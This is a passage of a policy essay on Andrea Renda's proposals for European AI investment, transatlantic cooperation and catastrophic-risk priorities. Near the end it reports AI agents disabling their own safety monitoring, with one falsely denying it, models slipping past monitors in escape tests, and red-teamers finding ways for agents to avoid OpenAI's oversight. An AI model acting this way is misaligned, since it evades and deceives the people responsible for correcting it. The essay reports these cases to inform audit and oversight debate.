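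Brookings lists 29 meetings of the forum up to March 2026, and their topics changed with the politics. In 2022 and 2023 participants discussed the EU's compliance checks and common standards. They turned to AI safety institutes in 2024, then to "sovereign" AI and the energy use of data centres in 2025. But the forum can't bind the governments that attend, and several of them have chosen quite different approaches to AI law. Its influence on any particular law is hard to trace.

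The EU-US Trade and Technology Council, which first met in September 2021, had more authority because ministers and commissioners led it. SWP's *Advancing European Internal and External Digital Sovereignty* (2022) says the EU initiated the council to help the two sides deal with their different ideas of digital sovereignty and the resulting market rules. *Strategic Autonomy Tech Alliances* (Timmers, 2022), a companion to Renda's FEPS brief, presents the council as a possible basis for an alliance that could increase innovation and reduce the temptation to subsidise national champions. But the council's founding statement preserved the "full regulatory autonomy" of both sides, so neither had to change its laws.

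In May 2023 the council's leaders announced plans for a voluntary AI code of conduct to give companies some common rules before binding laws applied. Renda took part in these discussions that summer. The work soon moved to the G7, which published a code for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. The council held its sixth ministerial meeting in April 2024, the last before Trump returned to office. His administration then dropped the Biden administration's AI safety initiative. CEPA thought this made transatlantic cooperation less likely.

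The loss of American support makes other partners more important to a coalition, but they are not easy to find. *Autonomy through partnerships* (2026), from the EU's foreign policy institute, EUISS, agrees that Europe can't achieve digital autonomy without partners. It notes that some possible partners have different priorities and political systems, so the EU has to balance cooperation against its own interests and values.

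### The proposal for a large European initiative

*Towards a European Large-Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, 2024) sets out the other half of the strategy, European technology, in more detail. It starts from the gap in investment. In 2023, private investors put EUR 62.5 billion into AI in the United States, but no more than EUR 9 billion in the EU and Britain combined. The EU alone received less than a tenth of the American figure. Renda wrote that Europe trains more advanced AI researchers than the United States does, but that many of them leave.

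Renda saw two dangers in this gap. The first was Europe's dependence on the United States. In the 2025 interview, Renda said that US companies supplied over 80% of Europe's cloud services and that about 95% of the AI models Europeans used came from the United States. This would not matter if the United States "remained a friendly ally", but Renda no longer thought Europe could assume that. The second was that private investors neglect useful applications. Renda said less than 1% of venture capital for AI had gone to sectors like energy, while most went to defence or to pursuing artificial general intelligence. This second danger is probably the best argument for public money, since more private investment of the same kind would not solve it.

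The proposed goal was for Europe to have cutting-edge, trustworthy AI in science, industry and public services by 2035. The initiative would cover everything from basic research to use, including computing power, data and skills. Renda estimated the cost at EUR 100-120 billion over seven years, with contributions from the EU budget, member states and private foundations.

A new institution would probably run it. Researchers, companies and governments would have a say in its direction, but Renda wanted a small number of entrepreneurial leaders to make the daily decisions and take calculated risks. They would fund several lines of research at once, since nobody knows which will succeed. The work would take place at sites across Europe under central coordination, and foreign researchers could join some projects.

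People often call this kind of plan a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries fund together. Several versions were already under discussion in 2024, and Renda wanted to combine them. CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories, wanted European alternatives to the leading generative models. Robert Praas, also of CEPS, proposed an open European language model in three sizes. The Italian digital policy expert Francesca Bria wanted a fund for public digital infrastructure.

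Two larger reports followed in early 2025. The Centre for Future Generations, another Brussels think tank, published a plan for a single "CERN for AI". Bria, Timmers and Gernone (2025), in *EuroStack*, proposed building European capacity in every layer of digital technology, from raw materials and chips to AI. Renda was a contributing expert, not a lead author, and wrote in an endorsement that policymakers "should not ignore such compelling evidence". *EuroStack* is the fullest plan for the European stack that Renda had called for in 2022.

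| Plan | What it would pay for | Proposed budget |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIRE | Alternatives to the leading generative models | EUR 100 billion, 2024-2029 |
| Praas | An open European language model | EUR 10 billion |
| Bria's fund | Public digital infrastructure | EUR 10 billion |
| Renda | Trustworthy AI for science, industry and public services | EUR 100-120 billion over seven years |
| Centre for Future Generations | A "CERN for AI" | EUR 30-35 billion |
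| Bria and colleagues | The whole technology stack | EUR 300 billion over ten years |

The Commission has launched smaller programmes, mostly for computing power. In January 2024 it opened Europe's public supercomputers to AI start-ups, which Renda called "only a very first step". It followed this with "AI factories", which cost EUR 2.1 billion and offer companies computing power and support. It also offered close to EUR 700 million for generative AI in strategic sectors, according to IDPC's *The European Commission publishes the Generative AI Outlook Report 2025*. In February 2025 it announced InvestAI, a plan to raise EUR 200 billion from public and private sources, including EUR 20 billion for much larger computing centres. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen compared these centres to CERN.

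Renda said in the 2025 interview the Commission had taken up the idea of a large initiative in its Competitiveness Compass, a plan for the European economy. But computing power is only one part of his proposal, and an announced initiative that depends on private money is not the same as a public research budget.

### Cost, focus and feasibility

Renda's initiative would cost more than Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, which has a budget of about EUR 95 billion. Renda answered that the United States and China spend far more each year, and that doing nothing also has a cost. Both points are true, but they don't show that the plan would be worth the money. Renda acknowledged this, and said clear answers were still needed on how Europe's AI market would develop without the initiative, whether trustworthy AI would cost more to use, and whether some products would reach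 the market later.

In a study six months later, Balland, Renda and their colleagues also recommended a "CERN for AI", but thought that Europe should close the funding gap more by freeing up private money than through government funding. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a strong open model, at a training cost that some estimated at 2% of OpenAI's, and the researchers thought European companies might be able to use similar methods. Such estimates often leave out earlier experiments and the price of the chips, so the real saving was probably smaller. Cheaper training would also help Europe's competitors, who could spend the savings on larger models.

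The lack of focus seems a more serious problem. CERN builds particle accelerators for physicists, while Renda's initiative would have to serve hospitals, robot makers, government offices and research laboratories. In 2019 Renda doubted that an EU research mission on AI could work, because there was "no single, easily specified set of milestones". The 2024 paper said that the objective must be specific and measurable, but the one it proposed has a date and no measure of success. Combining several plans may have won the initiative more supporters, but it also made it harder to set a clear target.

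Even with a better target, the EU would have to run the programme well. Renda noted that many member states want their own national champions, and that companies in Europe's main AI cities hardly cooperate. He also thought the EU's five existing research missions lacked features they needed to succeed. The plan for strong leaders with freedom to take risks is a sensible response, but governments that contribute billions of euros usually want some control over the spending.

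The timetable would be difficult too. Renda considered 2030 too early for such ambitious research and expected the main results by the end of 2034, when the EU's next long-term budget ends. AI changes much faster than EU budgets, so the managers would need the power to drop projects that newer technology had overtaken.

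## How seriously Renda takes catastrophic risk

Renda's dated comments on catastrophic risk suggest that he accepts that AI could cause mass death or an irreversible loss of human control, but thinks other harms are more pressing. These comments are brief, and some come from papers with co-authors. His view of the danger matters because he wants Europe to build advanced AI of its own.

### Statements from 2022 to 2026

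In their 2022 paper on the value chain, Engler and Renda wrote that the versatility of the newest models "should not raise excitement" about the imminent arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with cognitive abilities as general as a person's. The dangers they discussed came from ordinary products, such as a high-risk system built on a poorly documented model.

The public argument about human extinction from AI grew in 2023, while Renda was advising on the AI Act. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In October, a week before Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers signed a letter about losing control of autonomous AI, which The Next Web reported in *‘We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,’ warn top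 academics* (2023). It is not clear what Renda thought of either letter.

Renda came closest to commenting on Bletchley in a piece he co-wrote for Brookings, *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025). Renda and his co-authors counted the AI safety institutes that grew out of the summit among the most advanced of the new efforts to govern AI. They named bias, false content, cyberattacks and invasions of privacy as evident risks, and warned that the AI methods used to discover drugs could also help someone develop bioweapons. But they opposed a central global regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which OpenAI's Sam Altman and the UN Secretary-General had called for, because they thought AI was changing too fast, and countries' interests differed too much, for one body to manage.

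In an August 2025 interview, Funcas asked Renda about the biggest risks AI poses to society. "The number one risk is disinformation," Renda said, and mentioned Elon Musk's promotion of German parties that want to dismantle the EU. Renda's next concern was that companies would automate entry-level tasks and later lack experienced workers. Renda also criticised "so-so automation", which cuts both costs and quality, as when a chatbot replaces a human service agent. The published account mentions AGI as something "speculative" that attracts too much investment. It does not mention extinction, though a question about risks to society may not have prompted Renda to discuss it.

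In September 2026, Renda responded to a former Anthropic researcher's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade. According to Euronews' *AI isn't a threat if kept 'under control and public', expert says*, he said this was "not the first time" humans had built something that could kill everyone, and that "stupid technology" could do it too. Renda thought the main problem was that "we don't know enough" about what happens inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He called for "opening up and auditing much more" of it and for more public research, and said it was "very stupid" to give AI "powers we cannot control".

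In that account, Renda neither endorsed nor disputed the 10% figure. In the headline, his reassurance that AI is no threat depends on people keeping it under control and public.

### The case for starting with present harms

Governments can observe disinformation, lost jobs and bad automated services, and can check whether a remedy works. They can't do this with extinction.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make this argument more fully in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. They take long-term risks seriously but object to a common way of calculating them. If someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, the result outweighs any harm to people alive today. The 1%, like the former Anthropic researcher's 10%, is based on experts' personal judgement, since nobody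 can observe how often AI destroys civilisations.

Loi and colleagues also think such calculations favour dangers with short, simple causes. They consider a longer route to collapse comparably plausible, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, governments can no longer cooperate, and nobody can then deal with an existential threat. They admit that the claim of bias needs more empirical research. If they are right, disinformation could belong near the top of the list even for someone who worries mainly about extinction. Renda does not make this argument, but it fits his example, because parties that want to dismantle the EU would also dismantle one of the few bodies with binding powers over frontier models.

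Renda's point about jobs also concerns the long term, because junior staff learn by doing the simple tasks that companies can now give to AI. If companies stop hiring junior staff, fewer people will know a field well enough to notice an AI system's mistakes. Renda's example of so-so automation in the courts is weaker. He contrasted a ruling in five minutes with one in five years, but a five-year wait also harms the person waiting for the ruling.

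### The case for putting catastrophe first

Beth Barnes heads METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI models could cause catastrophic harm. She argued, in remarks quoted in The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’*, that even a 1% risk of an AI takeover would be too high to accept in order to get the benefits of AI sooner, "even if you only care about current humans". A 1% chance of a takeover that killed everyone would amount to about 80 million expected deaths.

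This version of the argument leaves out future generations, so it avoids the main objection from Loi and colleagues. The 1% is still a guess, but a lack of statistics doesn't make the risk small, and calling it negligible is also a guess.

Experts disagree about the size of the risk. Some consider human extinction plausible and others consider it implausible, according to the second International AI Safety Report, which drew on the advice of 100 specialists. With experts this divided, it would be hard to justify planning as if the risk were zero, though their disagreement doesn't prove that the danger is real.

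*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing that Renda co-wrote, summarises the first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The panel warned that by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. Delay matters most when the harm can't be undone. A government can still retrain people if it reacts late to job losses, but it may not get another chance if it reacts late to a loss of control over AI.

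Renda's remark that humans have built deadly things before presumably refers to nuclear weapons, among others. Governments responded to nuclear weapons with treaties, inspections and strict limits on who could hold the materials, so the comparison supports controlling AI too. But it may understate how hard that would be. As Kerry and colleagues pointed out, nuclear energy was never a broad general-purpose technology, while AI has dangerous uses and a vast number of ordinary ones.

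### How fast capabilities grow

Part of the disagreement is about how soon AI could become capable of causing a catastrophe. In 2022 Engler and Renda described the models of the time as "generally highly limited to a select number of tasks". They wrote that Google's PaLM could do many things with language but couldn't recommend films. They preferred the term "multi-task" to "general-purpose", and thought many basic limitations in the models' understanding would be hard to overcome.

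That was a fair description of the models of 2022, and AGI did not arrive in the next year or two. But the description soon went out of date. One chatbot can now suggest a film, write the software for a cinema's website and translate subtitles.

Renda's technical judgement of July 2024 became outdated sooner. In the paper on a European AI initiative, he drew on European researchers' criticism of generative AI and wrote that the American research community "seems to have lost interest" in reasoning. He thought Europe's strength in research could help it make progress in that area. That September, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. By February 2025, Renda and his co-authors were writing about "reasoning" models such as DeepSeek's R1.

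In Renda's defence, the 2024 paper mentioned "neuro-symbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logic, as a possible approach. The American laboratories mostly got their results by training language models further, but some recent work does combine neural networks with explicit logic. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Although it came from an American company, this is close to the kind of trustworthy reasoning Renda hoped for.

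These results make it harder to dismiss AGI as speculative, though mathematics is much easier to check than the work in most jobs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert did not expect AI to beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation until 2050. The institute polled the experts in the spring, before the autumn's results in mathematics. The UN panel found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, which would multiply it by three to eight in a year. Growth at that rate would make both Renda's worry about entry-level jobs and Barnes's worry about a takeover more urgent.

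### Whether developers can design control in

Renda's remark about "programming" suggests that AI gets dangerous powers because a developer chooses to grant them. This is true of permissions, since a company decides whether an agent may send emails, run code or reach the internet.

Developers can't easily withhold abilities that emerge in training, because they may not know the model has them. Kerry and colleagues noted that language models' skill at writing code had surprised the models' developers. They also quoted the first International AI Safety Report's finding that developers "still understand little" about how their models operate.

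Even permissions are hard to enforce. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied doing so. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models, when told to escape from weak simulated test environments, more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

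Companies can still do a good deal. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). So Renda's rule is sensible, but following it takes constant testing and has a commercial cost, because an agent with fewer permissions is less useful to customers.

### Evidence on persuasion

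Two experiments from 2026 bear on Renda's "number one risk". Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

In an experiment with 3,160 people, described in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot covertly argue against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

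AI can therefore be very persuasive when people are willing to have the argument, but a company would find it hard to change its users' politics quietly through an everyday assistant. A one-point shift could still decide a close vote if it lasted and reached enough people.

Neither result shows that disinformation is the greatest risk. Both experiments measured persuasion, which need not involve falsehoods, and neither measured the effect of fake images or of the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Renda's own example doesn't depend on AI, since the owner of a large platform can promote a party without it. Persuasive ability also matters to people who worry about losing control of AI, because a system that can out-argue experts might persuade its overseers not to shut it down.

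### Whether extreme risks crowd out present harms

Loi and colleagues argue that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is already harming. They cite the USD 336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research, and say that companies can use such research to look responsible while avoiding accountability for other harms. Although the figure shows that safety research is well funded, it doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to victims of biased software.

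Renda instead objects that investors pay companies to *build* AGI when they could be funding AI for energy. Someone who fears AGI could fully agree with this objection.

In EU law, the duties for the most capable models came into force on time, while those for recruitment and credit did not. This is weak evidence for the crowding-out argument, because lawmakers blamed the delay on late standards and unprepared authorities, which would have been a problem whatever anyone thought about extinction.

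There are also signs that experts can handle both kinds of risk together. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants at a July 2026 meeting of the forum Renda co-leads thought the main international reports were converging on a shared list of problems. The list included job losses and deepfake harassment as well as cyberattacks and biological dangers.

### Audits and frontier regulation

Renda doubts a forecast of extinction, but these statements don't show Renda opposing rules for frontier models. The 2024 paper called the adoption of the AI Act and the creation of the AI Office "important steps", and described the office as possibly the world's most powerful enforcement body for such models. The audits Renda asked for in 2026 would apply to the companies that worry Barnes.

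Some of that access came within weeks. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like its own employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

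OpenAI followed in November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

In an earlier test, two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward. The company now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. This is good evidence for Renda's view that outsiders knew too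 little about what was happening inside the laboratories.

The arrangements are still narrower than what Renda called for. Both companies agreed to them voluntarily and negotiated the terms. The arrangements also rely heavily on METR, which works inside both companies and, according to The Irish Times, has a contract to help the European Commission watch for loss of control. The Commission's AI Office, by contrast, can evaluate a model without the developer's invitation.
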